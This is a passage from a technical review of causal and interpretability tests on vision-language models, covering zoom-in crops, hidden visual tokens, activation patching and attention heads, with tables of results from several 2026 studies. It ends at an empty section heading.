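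Two of the examples show how each link can fail. Asked to count the objects in a picture of nine, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed only seven and answered "7", so its answer followed from its reasoning, but the reasoning was incomplete. On a number puzzle, GPT-4o reached 6 in its reasoning but answered 8. When it answered directly, it gave the correct number, 3.

Jin and colleagues also tracked expressions of doubt in the reasoning. Remarks about checking the image became less common as the text went on, while doubts about the argument peaked around the middle. A model can write that it is checking the image without doing so, but *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found a related decline with a more direct test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got worse at judging claims about the image as its reasoning progressed, until it was close to guessing. Further training that rewarded correct judgements kept its score at around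 0.9 throughout, so long reasoning does not inevitably cause the decline.

When Jin and colleagues covered essential details of the images, models expressed more doubt in their reasoning but still seldom declined to answer.

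## Testing whether image crops and hidden visual tokens matter

Written reasoning can miss details that are too small to see in the full image or too hard to put into words, so some vision-language models add visual steps to their reasoning. Each step is a mediator between the image and the answer, and researchers can replace it just as they edit written reasoning.

Some models can zoom in on part of an image by writing a request for that region, which software then crops, enlarges and adds to the input. The crop may show the number on a distant player's shirt, which the model couldn't read in the full photograph.

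Another kind of model uses hidden visual tokens. A language model normally converts its last internal vector into a word at each step. These models skip the conversion for a few steps and feed the vector back in as the next input. Their developers intend the vectors to work like a mental picture, such as one of a rotated shape. Nobody can read these tokens, but a researcher can swap one for another.

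### Replacing the crops

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six open models that can zoom in on images, using five benchmarks about small details in large images. In their causal graph, the image and question affect the answer directly and also determine the call, which is the model's request for a crop. The call has an intended path to the answer through the returned crop and a shortcut through the act of calling itself. For example, a model that writes "let's zoom in to confirm" may become more confident in its guess whatever the crop shows.

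The researchers intervened at three levels:

- For the policy, they switched zooming off and compared accuracy with and without it.
- For the trajectory, meaning a whole run, they replaced every returned crop with one of the same size from a random place in the same image.
- For a single step, they replaced one crop and measured the model's preference between the answer options immediately afterwards.

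Zooming helped some models much more than others. Mini-o3 gained the most, 21.3 points on the VisualProbe benchmark, while Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.7 points on MME-RealWorld-Lite. The table shows accuracy on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details.

| Model | No zooming | Real crops | Irrelevant crops | Runs that hit the call limit | Irrelevant crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% | not tested |
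| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% | not tested |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% | not tested |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% | 69.6% |

DeepEyes did just as well with irrelevant crops. In one run, the researchers asked what a glove was made of and returned random noise instead of a crop. The model wrote that the glove had a smooth texture, as rubber does, and answered "rubber". Thyme's small drop is less informative because Thyme made only about 0.1 calls per question, so there were few crops to replace.

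Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, but this drop doesn't measure how much the model relied on the crops, because runs that reached the limit of 12 calls without an answer counted as wrong. The model often detected that a crop didn't match its request and requested another. Its average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and most runs reached the limit.

Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test and made each model answer when it reached the limit. Accuracy recovered to 36.6% for Mini-o3 and to about 70% for the two Qwen models. The researchers attribute part of the remaining drop to the loss of useful evidence. But Mini-o3 still had the full image, and it had scored 82.3% without any crops. Losing the crops' evidence could explain a fall to about that level. The rest of the drop probably comes from the model's reaction to a series of irrelevant pictures.

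### Visual Evidence Gain

The single-step test avoids these extra calls. For a multiple-choice question, let g be the probability of the correct option minus the probability of the strongest wrong option. It ranges from −1 to 1. To read g, the researchers add the marker that opens the final answer and compare the probabilities of the option letters. They do this before the call, after the real crop and after an irrelevant crop:

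gain with the real crop = g(real) − g(before)

gain with an irrelevant crop = g(irrelevant) − g(before)

Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) is the first gain minus the second. The term g(before) cancels:

VEG = g(real) − g(irrelevant)

Suppose that g is 0.2 before the call, 0.7 after the real crop and 0.6 after an irrelevant one. The real crop raises g by 0.5 and the irrelevant one raises it by 0.4, so the VEG is 0.1. The earlier reasoning and the call are identical in both runs, so only the crop's content can cause the difference. The researchers average over three irrelevant crops to reduce the influence of chance.

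VEG is closer to the total indirect effect than to the natural indirect effect, which Wang and colleagues describe it as estimating. Both runs use the real call, so VEG includes any interaction between the call and the crop.

| Average over calls on V* | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with the real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Gain with an irrelevant crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
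| VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with VEG within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls made when g was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| VEG of the other calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

Rounding explains why two of the VEG values differ by 0.001 from the subtraction.

For DeepEyes, an irrelevant crop produced 87% of the gain, so the crop's content was not responsible for that part. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the shortcut through the tool call. It could also come from the method, because the first measurement forces the model to answer just when it has decided to look more closely. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, acknowledge this problem in a similar measure.

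For Qwen3-VL-8B, nearly all of the gain depended on the crop's content, but its crops could also mislead it. VEG averaged 0.28 in runs that ended with the right answer and −0.20 in runs that ended with a wrong one. The overall average of 0.198 understates how strongly the crops affected the model because helpful and harmful effects partly cancel.

### When the model is already sure

A crop cannot add much if the model already strongly prefers the right answer. If g is 0.97 before the call, no crop can raise it by more than 0.03. Wang and colleagues call a model saturated when g is above 0.95.

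Qwen3-VL-8B was saturated before 64% of its calls. Those calls had an average VEG of about zero, while the rest averaged 0.55. The model used crops when it was uncertain, but it often made a call after it had already reached the right answer. Such a call wastes computation, but it isn't evidence of a language prior, since the model may have gotten the answer from the full image. DeepEyes made little use of crops even when it was uncertain. Of the first calls it made before saturation, 73.5% had a VEG within 0.01 of zero.

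### Sorting the runs into four groups

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort every run into one of four groups:

- A "no-call" run requests no crop.
- A run is "calling without looking" if the model is saturated before its first call or if no crop has a VEG of at least 0.01.
- A run is "looking without planning" if a crop helps, but the model continues to make calls after becoming saturated or reaches the call limit.
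- The remaining runs are "calibrated".

They then split the accuracy gain from zooming between the groups. A group's contribution is its share of the runs multiplied by its average gain. For example, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs were calibrated, and these gained 36.2 points on average, so they contributed 7.6 points. The table shows each group's share on V*, with its contribution in brackets, in points.

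| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

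Wang and colleagues conclude that a calibrated minority of runs produces most of the gain. This describes Qwen3-VL-8B well but Mini-o3 less well, because Mini-o3's calibrated runs gained 7.3 points on average, while its other two groups with calls gained 5.5 and 5.9.

The concentration also follows partly from the definitions. A calibrated run must contain a crop that moved the model towards the right answer, so this group includes many runs in which zooming helped. When the model was sure of the right answer from the start, zooming could help little.

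The name "calling without looking" can mislead too, because the group includes runs in which every crop pushed the model away from the right answer. In the runs that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, even the most helpful crop had an average VEG of −0.43, so the model was responding to the crops.

The model's written reasoning gives some independent support for the grouping. The final answer appeared in the reasoning before the call in about 58% of the runs labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28% of the calibrated runs.

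### Whether the training reward is the cause

Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the model used the crop, and needless calls are not penalized. Wang and colleagues suggest that this kind of reward causes both failures, but they did not test this, which they say would require matched training runs that differ only in the reward.

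Peng and colleagues ran such a comparison. They count a call as useful only if the correct answer scores higher with the real crop than it does when the model answers immediately or receives a random crop. They call all other calls spurious. The random-crop comparison is essentially VEG. Each training run started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had already learned to zoom from example solutions.

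| Training | Average accuracy, seven benchmarks | Calls per question, V* | Spurious calls, V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.0% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Added bonus for useful calls and charge for others | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

Before training with the outcome-only reward, 88.2% of calls were already spurious, so that reward did not create the problem here. It made the model call less often but did little to make the remaining calls useful. The drop to 31.4% with the added reward is partly expected, because that reward is based on the same quantities that define a spurious call. In a separate check that stopped the model at its first call, using the real crop instead of a random one raised accuracy by 11.0 points after the new training, compared with 1.7 points after outcome-only training.

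Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, propose that another cause is the many training questions that don't require zooming. They replaced each model's first crop and checked whether the text the model generated next described the object in question as visible. DeepEyes's text did so for 98.8% of crops that did not contain the object. Text from another model, CodeV, failed to do so for 87.9% of crops that did contain it.

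When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its false claims rose from 51.7% to 100%, while its accuracy on V* without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so it needed the crops less. DeepEyes's training also gave a bonus for calls, so this is not a clean test of outcome-only rewards. *FaithEyes* (2026) criticises such a flat bonus because it rewards a call whether or not the crop is useful.

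Zhao and colleagues trained their own model, FaithTWI, on new questions about small objects. They kept selecting questions that the current model would answer more accurately with the right crop, and they rewarded correct answers without zooming when the model didn't need to zoom. FaithTWI made false claims about only 2.2% of the crops without the object and missed the object in 8.7% of the crops that contained it. On HR-Bench 8K, a benchmark of very large images, it scored 77.3% with zooming and 71.5% without.

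Their comparisons only weakly support the explanation based on training questions. False claims rose only to 7.4% without the selection and the extra reward, but to 96.3% without the 1,000 example solutions that came before reinforcement learning. Showing the model how to respond to a crop, including one that missed the target, seems to have done much more to prevent false claims.

### Rewarding crops that contain the answer

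In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu and colleagues test how much the crops matter by replacing them with crops from the wrong place while keeping the text fixed. On V*, this lowered accuracy by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner. Inserting mistakes in the text lowered it by 13.09 and 8.20 points, respectively.

The crops had a small effect, perhaps because the model ignored them or because the fixed text already repeated what the real crops showed. Wang and colleagues avoid this leak by letting the model write new text after every false crop, but this leads to extra calls. VEG avoids both problems by reading the scores immediately after the crop. For DeepEyes, all three methods indicate that the crops matter little.

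Liu and colleagues then changed the training reward:

reward = accuracy + format + α × sufficiency × compactness

Sufficiency is 1 if a separate vision-language model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. Compactness compares the number of crop tokens in this attempt with the average across several attempts at the same question, so smaller crops score higher. The constant α sets the weight of this part of the reward. Without the compactness term, the model learned to request very large crops, sometimes the entire image, which are sufficient but no longer show where the evidence is.

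The new reward improved the crops much more than it improved the model's use of them. On V*, the judge GPT-4o could answer 75.9% of questions from the crops alone, up from 41.0% for Pixel-Reasoner. But replacing the crops lowered accuracy by only 3.66 points, while introducing mistakes into the text lowered it by 17.80 points. The model depended more on both the crops and the text than before, and the increase was larger for the text.

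### Replacing hidden visual tokens

Hidden tokens, like written reasoning, must change when the image changes, and changing them must change the answer. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that current models largely fail both tests.

For the first test, the researchers ran two general-purpose models, Monet and LVR, on 100 questions from five benchmarks, and ran a third model, Mirage, on navigation puzzles. Tokens at the same position were very similar across inputs, even when the image and question were completely different. They also became more alike as the model generated more of them.

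For the second test, the researchers replaced all of Monet's hidden tokens with one fixed vector. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 0.7 on MME-RealWorld-Lite. They also gave Monet its hidden tokens without the image and asked 30 new questions about the regions that the tokens should have represented. Monet scored 76.67% with the image, but with the tokens in its place it did worse than when it guessed from the text alone.

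Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tried several replacements for the hidden visual tokens in four models. They also inserted "oracle tokens" computed from the correct helper image, usually a crop of the relevant region. The table gives accuracy on VisCoT, a dataset used in training three of the models. LanteRn and Monet were tested after reinforcement learning.

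| Hidden tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| From part of an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| Random noise | 61% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Oracle | 63% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

No model depended much on its own tokens, and even the oracle tokens helped little. The models therefore fail both because they generate poor tokens and because they make little use of good ones.

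The result of this test depends on what replaces the hidden tokens. Before reinforcement learning, Monet scored 76% with its hidden tokens and 78% without them, but 41% when the researchers set them to zero. The zeros disrupted the model, so the drop doesn't show that it needed the tokens.

*CALR* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for the model RoT. Deleting or randomising its hidden tokens lowered accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with tokens from another problem left accuracy at 42%. RoT's accuracy therefore depended on having tokens of a familiar kind in that position, but hardly on whether they came from the problem it was solving.

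Even the accuracy gain from hidden tokens may have little to do with their content. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) kept only the markers that open and close the block of hidden tokens, and in several settings this preserved 78% to 100% of the gain. The markers may act as a signal to answer in a certain way or to attend to the image differently.

### Why models ignore their hidden tokens

Viveiros and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training data. The model learns to predict the correct text and to make its hidden tokens resemble the oracle tokens. But the helper image is usually a crop of the picture the model already has, so the model can learn to answer without the tokens.

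To test whether hidden visual tokens matter, researchers trained one version of LanteRn with oracle tokens and another with empty placeholders. Both scored 79%. They then trained a version on pictures with the relevant region covered, so that only the oracle tokens contained the evidence. It scored 75% with those tokens and between 59% and 61% with uninformative ones. The model could therefore learn to use hidden tokens when they held evidence missing from the picture.

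They also made a puzzle with Tetris-like shapes. The model sees one shape before and after a rotation and must pick the picture that shows another shape after the same rotation. The helper image shows the rotation, which is harder to work out from the original picture than a crop is.

| Hidden tokens | Accuracy (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| From an unrelated helper image | 30% |
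| Random noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |
| Model trained with placeholders | 34% |

The model had learned to use the oracle tokens but not to produce them. When the researchers ranked all the oracle tokens by similarity to the model's own, the matching ones were in the top ten for only 2.2% of puzzles, about the rate expected by chance. Better training questions alone would therefore not solve the problem.

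*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) presents ReaLVR, a training method meant to make the answer depend more on the hidden tokens. The paper tests this by replacing the tokens that receive the most attention while keeping everything else fixed. It reports that this replacement changes the correct answer's probability more after ReaLVR training.

Li and colleagues instead replaced the hidden tokens with words. They used a language model to describe each helper image in Monet's training data, then trained a model called CapImagine on the descriptions. It scored 85.9% on V*, compared with 83.3% for Monet and 82.7% for a version of CapImagine with a placeholder instead of the descriptions. However, the descriptions made no difference on HR-Bench 4K, where both versions of CapImagine scored 74.1%.

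When the researchers altered CapImagine's descriptions, its accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. They conclude that words have a much stronger causal effect than hidden tokens. But the comparison is uneven, because the altered descriptions implied a wrong answer, while the fixed vector in Monet did not imply any answer. A fairer test would replace the descriptions with irrelevant ones.

### Removing every other route from image to answer

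Models can ignore their hidden tokens because the image tokens are still available when they answer. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, remove this alternative. Their design, CVRR, is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and has three stages:

1. The first 20 layers process the image and question as usual, so the vectors for the question's words take in information from the image.
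2. The model runs layer 21 four times. Each time, it updates the question's vectors while reading the same image information again.
3. It discards the image tokens and all stored values that came from the image. Only the question's final vectors carry visual information to the answer.

CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, slightly above the original model's 79.6%. Park and colleagues also retrained six other hidden-token models without the direct route from the image to the answer. None scored above 39.8%, little better than the 35.6% the original model scored when the researchers passed on only vectors from the question without the image. Forcing the answer through hidden tokens is therefore not enough if those tokens don't contain the visual information.

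When the researchers replaced CVRR's final vectors with vectors from an example with a different answer, accuracy on V* fell to 14.0%. As they acknowledge, the design guarantees this dependence. It also guarantees the result of a more careful test, which used pairs of similar pictures with the same question but different answers. Swapping the vectors within a pair lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%. After the swap, the model has exactly the information it would have received from the other picture. Because there are only two possible answers, each answer that was right for that picture is now wrong, and vice versa, so accuracy must be 100% − 73.3% = 26.7%.

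With only one pass through layer 21, the model scored 75.4% on V*, so the ordinary layers accounted for most of its accuracy there. The extra passes mattered more on MMVP, a benchmark of similar picture pairs, where the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 22.7% after one pass to 52.7% after four. When the researchers retrained the model with four passes but no further access to the image information, that share was only 18.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from renewed access to the image information rather than from extra computation alone.

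The researchers also combined the question's vectors from one picture with the image information from another. The later passes moved the model's answers towards the picture that supplied the image information. Blocking the connections from the question to the image almost eliminated this 14.8-point effect. Unlike the tests that replace the final vectors, this one could have failed, because the model could have ignored the image after the first pass.

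## Looking inside the network: which parts carry the visual evidence

Most vision-language models have no separate visual step to replace, but researchers can swap the internal values that a model computes at any layer, a technique called activation patching. Park and colleagues did this when they combined vectors from two pictures. Swapping whole images shows that an answer depends on the picture, and patching can show which parts of the network carry the visual evidence.

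Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020 to study gender bias. Researchers now apply it to vision-language models, often with pictures of objects in the wrong colour.

### Patching a blue banana

After each layer, the model holds one vector for every position in the sequence, which means one for each image token and each token of the question. Suppose a researcher has two pictures that differ only in the colour of a banana. Patching then takes four steps:

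1. Run the model on the blue banana with the question "What color is the banana?" and record the answer, "blue".
2. Run it on the yellow banana with the same question and store the vectors after a chosen layer.
3. Run it on the blue banana again, but replace the vectors at some positions in that layer with the stored ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the result with the first run.

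Let b be the blue picture, y the yellow one and M the patched values. The effect of the patch on an answer's score is:

Y(b, M(y)) − Y(b, M(b))

Patching M's values from the yellow run into the blue run gives the natural indirect effect through M, with the blue picture as the reference input. Only the patched values switch to "yellow", while every other path still carries the blue picture. Patching from the blue run into the yellow run gives the total indirect effect with its sign reversed. The two effects differ in size if the paths interact.

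If the researcher patches every position in a layer, the model produces the same next word as it does for the yellow banana, because the later layers compute only from that layer's output. The patch therefore measures the total effect of changing the picture, whichever layer the researcher chose.

### What moved the answers in nine models

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues studied ten open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026). They patched nine of the models, using 100 pairs of pictures for each model.

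To choose a layer, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vector at the last position after each layer. This gives the scores the answers would have if the model stopped at that layer. They patched near the crossover, the layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow". The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed from the unusual colour to the usual one.

| Model | Crossover, share of depth | All positions patched | Image positions only | Text positions only |
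|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 36% | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| InternVL2-26B | 37% | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-Next | 40% | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 42% | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 52% | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60% | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82 | 57 | 0 |

The figures of 60% to 84% in the third column are total effects, so patching all positions at another layer should give about the same result. This weakens Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' use of them as evidence that the crossover layer causes the decision. Comparing image and text positions is more informative, because it shows that the image positions still carry most of the difference between the pictures at these layers.

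In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image positions alone changed 57 answers, patching the text positions alone changed none, and patching both changed 82. The extra 25 changes come from an interaction between the two. By that layer, the question's vectors probably already contain some colour information, so patching only the image positions leaves some information about the original blue in place.

The researchers attribute this gap to the model's architecture and note that it disappears in larger models. Depth could also explain the gap, because the two models with a large gap also had the latest crossovers. Separating the two explanations would require patching the small and large models at the same relative depth.

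They also say that the changed answers moved from the visual answer to the prior. However, the copied values come from a picture of a yellow banana, so "yellow" is both the usual colour and the colour in that picture. A picture of a green banana would be a better source, because a change to "green" would show that the patch carried a visible colour.

### Why patching the last position had no effect

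Studies of text-only models often patch just the last position, where the model produces its answer. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did this, at most 1% of answers changed to the usual colour. They conclude that this method fails for vision-language models because visual information is spread over many image tokens.

A simpler explanation is the choice of layer. The colour has to reach the last position before the model can name it. If the researcher patches that position at too early a layer, there is little colour information to copy, and later layers still read "blue" from the image positions.

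Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, patched the last position of Qwen2-VL-7B at every layer with activations from another run. Each picture showed three coloured squares, and the question asked for the colour of a square next to another one. The patch had no effect up to layer 19. At layers 20 to 22, the model looked up the location from the other run's question in its own picture and named the colour there. From layer 23, it named the colour from the other run. The examples that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues show for the same model use layer 18.

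In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar sequence in Qwen3-VL-8B. Their pictures are rows of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and a typical question is which letter is inside the star. They compared pairs of runs with different pictures and questions. They chose each pair so that the model's answer would be a different letter depending on whether they copied a location, a request, a layout or a finished answer from one run to the other.

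Patching the last position changed almost nothing up to layer 20. At layers 23 to 29, it copied a location from the other run, so the model gave the letter at that location in its own picture. From layer 30, it copied the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases, so last-position patching does work in these models.

### Whether the evidence was missing or outweighed

If a model says a blue banana is yellow, the network may have failed to register the blue, or its language prior may have outweighed the visual evidence. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue from three kinds of evidence that the second explanation is usually correct.

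The average distance between each model's internal vectors for the blue and yellow pictures was similar whether "blue" or "yellow" won, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20 across the ten models. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a fact from internal vectors, could detect the visible colour a tenth of the way through each network and were about equally confident whichever word won. Across seven models, the final gap between the two scores correlated strongly with success (0.847), while the distance between the vectors did not (0.198).

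The last comparison is nearly circular. The researchers counted a success whenever the visible colour had the higher final score, so a model with a larger average gap in favour of "blue" will usually have more successes.

The definition also affects the other comparisons. InternVL2-8B succeeded on 58% of 493 pictures by its final scores, but it answered 83.6% correctly in a later test on 293 of them. Chance differences between the two sets can't plausibly explain the gap. The model therefore probably answered many of the supposed failures correctly, and they may have been counted as failures because its reply began with a word other than a colour. If so, the similarity of internal vectors between successes and failures is weaker evidence about real mistakes.

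*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studies the wrong answers LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B give when asked about the colour, material or shape of an object in an ordinary photograph. One probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens covering the object and checks whether the correct word, such as "red", ranks above its alternatives. A separate probe checks whether the model has located the object.

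Both probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The researchers then added noise to the object to estimate how often the probes report no evidence when there is none, and calculated a lower bound:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (the same share after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the first share is 15.6%. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that the second is about 69%. Qwen's bound is 61.0%.

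The bound requires the probes to mark evidence as missing at least as often when it is truly absent as they do after the noise. This could fail if the probe for "yellow" responds to bananas in general. Noise hides both the banana and its colour, so the probe would find nothing. But if the network had registered the banana and missed only its colour, the probe would still indicate "yellow", and the bound would be too high.

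Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence, compared with 12% of the others. This gives some independent support to the probe results. Unused evidence therefore seems to be a common cause of errors in these models, but its exact share is uncertain.

### Keeping the picture and changing the question

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, also used pictures of objects in unusual colours, but they kept the picture the same and changed the question. For a blue strawberry, they asked either what colour the strawberry was "here" (correct answer: "blue") or what colour a strawberry is "usually" (correct answer: "red").

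The five models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, answered at least 86% of the questions about the visible colour correctly. They answered over 90% of the questions about the usual colour correctly with ordinary pictures, but between 17.7% and 55.7% with recoloured ones. In this test, the picture overrode knowledge that the models should have used.

The researchers then patched the last position between the two runs and calculated a restoration score:

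restoration = (patched gap − original gap) / (source gap − original gap)

The gap is the score of "red" minus the score of "blue". If it is −2 in the original run, 3 in the run that supplies the values and 1 after patching, then patching raises the gap by 3 and the two runs differ by 5, so the restoration score is 3/5, or 0.6.

Lietzow and colleagues used this score to select between 2.5% and 4.8% of each model's attention heads. They call most of these "promoting" heads, because patching them moved the answer towards the run that supplied the values. When they set the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero, 68% to 96% of the "usual colour" answers changed to the visible colour, while at most 7.5% of the "visible colour" answers changed to the usual colour. They conclude that these models report what is in the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override that default.

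As a check, they selected a new set of heads by keeping the question the same and changing the picture. The table shows how many answers changed when they disabled each set.

| Model | Heads found by changing the question: usual-colour answers | The same heads: visible-colour answers | Heads found by changing the picture: usual-colour answers | The same heads: visible-colour answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
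| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

The researchers see the check as support for their conclusion, since disabling the new heads changed at most 40.6% of the visible-colour answers. But the asymmetry reversed in three of the five models, where disabling the new heads mostly changed visible-colour answers and left usual-colour answers unchanged. Part of the original asymmetry therefore comes from how the researchers selected the heads. The visible-colour answers still seem harder to disrupt, perhaps because more heads can supply them.

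The two studies examine different mistakes, which is why their results may appear to conflict. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ask for the visible colour and study the minority of cases in which the model gives the usual colour instead. Lietzow and colleagues mostly study the reverse failure, in which what the picture shows overrides the prior, and they patch only pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly. Both studies find that a model can hold the information it needs and still give the wrong answer.

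The two studies' results for the last position are also compatible. Lietzow and colleagues found that patching that position at layer 12 of LLaVA-NeXT changed half of the "usual colour" answers to the visible colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched a model of the same name near layer 12 and saw almost no effect, but their patch had to carry the colour itself. Lietzow and colleagues used the same picture in both runs, so their patch only had to carry the instruction to report the visible colour, and later layers could then get the colour from the image.

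### A small number of attention heads

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, looked for the heads that recognise an object and those that locate it. They made 50 pairs of pictures by painting out one object, and tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5-8B. They copied the output of one head at a time from the run with the object into the run without it. For each head, they calculated a mediation fraction:

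mediation fraction = (P_without − P_patched) / (P_without − P_with)

P is the perplexity of the correct output, which is lower when the model gives that output a higher probability. A fraction of 1 means that one head's output alone closed the whole gap between the two runs.

Almost all heads had fractions close to zero. The important ones were mostly in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Recognising an object and locating it depended on largely different heads, with at most two in common among the top ten for each task. Disabling heads in order of importance reduced the ability to locate objects much faster than disabling heads with fractions near zero.

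Disabling the heads that mattered most for recognition also made the models much worse at locating objects. Schaumlöffel and colleagues therefore suggest that the models first identify an object and then work out where it is.

### Important tokens outside the object

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, asked whether the image tokens that matter most are the ones that cover the object. They began with CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. They added noise to a picture, restored the original vector for one token at one layer of the encoder, and measured how much of the score came back:

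causal contribution = (score after restoring − noisy score) / (original score − noisy score)

The correlation between each token's contribution and its overlap with a box around the object was only 0.062 in CLIP and between −0.02 and 0.09 in six vision-language models. Some of the most influential tokens lay completely outside the box.

The low correlation partly reflects the size of the boxes, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models rely on irrelevant parts of the picture. The overlap score divides the area that the token's patch and the box share by the total area they cover. A patch completely inside a box 20 times its size therefore scores only 0.05. One influential token that Kumar S and colleagues give as an example scored 0.049, so it could have been entirely inside the box.

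A token outside an object can still carry information about it, because the encoder mixes information between patches. Cui and colleagues trained probes to predict the order of three objects from the tokens that covered them. The same probes worked on background tokens, where their predictions formed strips in line with each object.

The researchers then swapped the tokens of the left and right squares between two runs, keeping the colours the same. The answer did not reliably change unless they also swapped the strips of background around the squares. So the background tokens carried information about the squares that helped to determine the answer. This experiment tested the order of the squares, and it does not show that background tokens also carry colour.

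Results from Schaumlöffel and colleagues suggest that most of the information about an object's identity stays close to the object. They replaced some of the image tokens with an average image token. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy.

| Tokens replaced | Share of image tokens | Locating the object | Recognising the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 35.3% | 58.1% |
| Random | 8% | 35.1% | 56.6% |
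| Touching the object | 8% | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| Touching the object, plus one ring around it | 14% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Unusually large vectors ("register" tokens) | 1% | 35.1% | 59.5% |

The object's tokens mattered most. Register tokens, which some researchers think hold information about the whole picture, hardly mattered. Replacing the ring of neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy further, even though those tokens did not touch the object, so some information about the object had probably spread to them. The researchers had kept only pictures in which the models stopped reporting the object once it was painted out, which excluded cases where the background alone was enough for the models to report it.

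The location of an important token therefore doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut. A better test would take two pictures that differ only in the object and copy the background tokens from one to the other. If the answer changes, those tokens carried information about the object. If researchers instead change only the background and the answer changes when it should not, the model relies on irrelevant features of the background.

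### Internal states that no picture would produce

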